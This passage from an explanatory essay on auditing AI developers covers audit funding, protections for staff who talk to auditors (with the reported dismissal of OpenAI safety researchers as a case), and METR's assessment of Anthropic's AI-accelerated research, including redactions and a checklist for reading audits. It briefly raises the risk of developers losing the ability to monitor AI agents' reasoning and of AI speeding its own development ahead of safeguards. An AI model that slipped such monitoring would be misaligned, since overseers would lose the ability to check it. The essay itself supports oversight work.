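A levy would come closest to the Gujarat arrangement. A public body would charge every large developer, perhaps according to revenue, then appoint and pay the auditors. American listed companies have long paid a levy for the board that inspects their auditors, although each company still pays its own auditor. A levy would need legislation, and the companies would probably lobby over its size. With only six payers, each would supply a large share of the budget, so the amount should not depend on annual negotiations with them. A levy could also pay for computing, so auditors would need fewer gifts.

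A liability insurer that pays for an audit loses money if the audit is too lenient. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. An AI insurer could demand an audit before covering a developer. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. It also has little reason to look for broken promises that are unlikely to lead to a claim, or to publish what it finds. Insurers have few past AI accidents from which to calculate a premium. An insurer that wants more customers may also advertise an easy audit.

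A levy is the best of these ways to fund compulsory audits. For voluntary audits, donations are probably better than fees from the developer being audited, provided the developer sets the amount of any free computing before the work starts and the auditor publishes its value.

### Protecting people who talk to auditors

An auditor verifying declared practices can learn a lot from records. Even if an engineer is too frightened to talk about a sampled launch, the launch's timestamps may show that the review came too late. A search for undeclared violations depends much more on staff, because they know what the records leave out and may be the only source the company's managers didn't choose.

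In the earlier deterrence example, verification combined with a 16% chance of a confirmed tip detects about 20% of hidden violations, just enough to deter them. If fear of speaking up halves the chance of a tip to 8%, detection falls to about 13%. The expected penalty then falls from 10 to 6.3, so the developer profits from hiding the violation.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

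The researchers dispute this explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

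Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement OpenAI made on 9 October. OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It did not say what information the three had mishandled, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

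The public evidence can't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true if a researcher shared something relevant with METR that company policy did not allow him to share. The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals and the way OpenAI discussed them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Such fear would harm an audit even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff don't know what they were or which conversations are safe.

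An audit agreement can remove much of that uncertainty:

- Employees may tell the auditor anything relevant to the mandate, including trade secrets, without breaching company policy. The auditor's own duty of confidentiality protects the secrets.
- Employees may talk to the auditor in private, and managers may not ask who did. METR proposed private staff interviews in October, but OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research restrict them.
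- An independent person keeps a confidential list of everyone who has spoken to the auditor. Before the company dismisses or demotes anyone who works on models or safety, it gives this person written reasons, which the person reviews if the employee is on the list.
- The auditor may go on talking to employees after they leave, and no severance agreement may forbid it.
- The auditor reports how often the company took action against people on the list and whether it justified each case, without identifying anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

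The company should still be able to cut off someone's computer access immediately if it suspects a leak, and to dismiss an employee who sends secrets to anyone else. The protections for employees should also appear in employment contracts or in law, because employees may have no right to enforce them if they are only in the agreement between the developer and the auditor.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

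METR had excellent access for its assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, but very limited freedom to publish. It wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous abilities could appear before a developer has safeguards ready.

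METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

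METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents. It also held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's explanation that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive and that the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities.

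#### What METR concluded

Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's guess was about 80%.

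The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

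METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

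The public sentence may therefore have accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An auditor who saw only the public version could hardly have discovered this.

#### What Anthropic removed

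METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its right to redact is much narrower under the separate embedded arrangement it announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could also tell readers where its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

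Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

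This argument is serious because a report on dangerous acceleration should not show rivals how to accelerate. It also suits a company that wants to keep its methods secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Redactions can leave a report credible, unlike those in the November assessment, which removed much of the reason to believe it. METR also redacted parts of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR later listed these categories and said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

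#### What a reader can still infer

| Finding | Public support | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Models improved about twice as fast | The benchmark figures, with their range and alternative analyses | Progress on tasks with clear answers probably sped up, but the size is uncertain |
| AI caused most of the speed-up | Interviews and surveys; much of the rest is redacted | METR's judgement, which outsiders can't check |
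| No bottleneck is likely to prevent further progress within a year | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | Weak reassurance for anyone predicting a slowdown; METR's view changed several times as it learned more |
| The public August report understated the speed-up | Wording from both versions and the figure of 1.97 | Fairly strong support for METR's criticism |

METR's overall estimate of about 2 is very close to the benchmark figure of 1.9, so the hidden evidence, taken together, probably didn't point to a very different number. Readers can't tell whether that evidence strongly supported the estimate or just didn't contradict it.

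The headline also can't be counted as an admission against Anthropic's interests, because the company planned to sell shares to the public that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline is.

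The missing evidence also makes it hard for outsiders to check a safety commitment. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a post thezvi quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement about this, which is the situation Cotra had warned about in September.

Some compromises would protect real secrets. An independent scientist could read the full version and say publicly whether the short version represents it fairly. Anthropic could publish ranges instead of exact figures, or release the redacted passages after a year, when they would be less useful to rivals. A regulator could receive the full report immediately. Thezvi wants Congress to obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

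### A checklist for reading a published audit

The table lists seven things to check in any audit and applies them to METR's November assessment.

| Check | Question for the reader | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Did the auditor verify declared practices, search for undeclared problems, or both? | An open question about the speed of research, with a companion review of Anthropic's own risk claims |
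| Exclusions | Which models, teams, dates or subjects did the audit leave out, and who decided? | Particularly sensitive interview topics; the division of computing power, which Anthropic dropped |
| Evidence taken on trust | Which facts came only from the company, and did the auditor test them? | Records and interviews from inside Anthropic; METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models |
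| Redactions | Who could remove text, on what grounds, and did the removals affect the conclusions? | Anthropic, for any non-public information; yes, heavily |
| Right of reply | Could the company correct facts without rewriting the verdict? | Anthropic's staff gave feedback, METR controlled its conclusions, and McCandlish replied in public |
| Expiry date | When will the conclusion be too old to rely on? | It describes October 2026, and METR published no forecasts for future models |
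| Follow-up of faults | Who has to fix each fault, by when, and who will check? | Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks; readers can check whether it addresses the criticism of the August report |

A report without redactions can still rest on evidence that readers never see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines an Anthropic report that had no specific redactions Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether omitting that evidence was appropriate. Readers therefore need to know both what the company removed from the audit and what evidence it never published.

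To give the company a right of reply, the auditor should send it a draft, set a deadline for comments and publish a list of any corrections that changed a finding. The company can publish its objections next to the report. A fault remains open until the auditor has tested the repair, because the company's announcement of a fix is only another unverified claim.

All audits should have an expiry date, but few do. A report on an AI developer should expire when the developer's staff start using a substantially more capable model, when the developer rewrites the relevant commitment, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If METR is right that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace, a report that used to stay useful for a year may now be out of date after six months.
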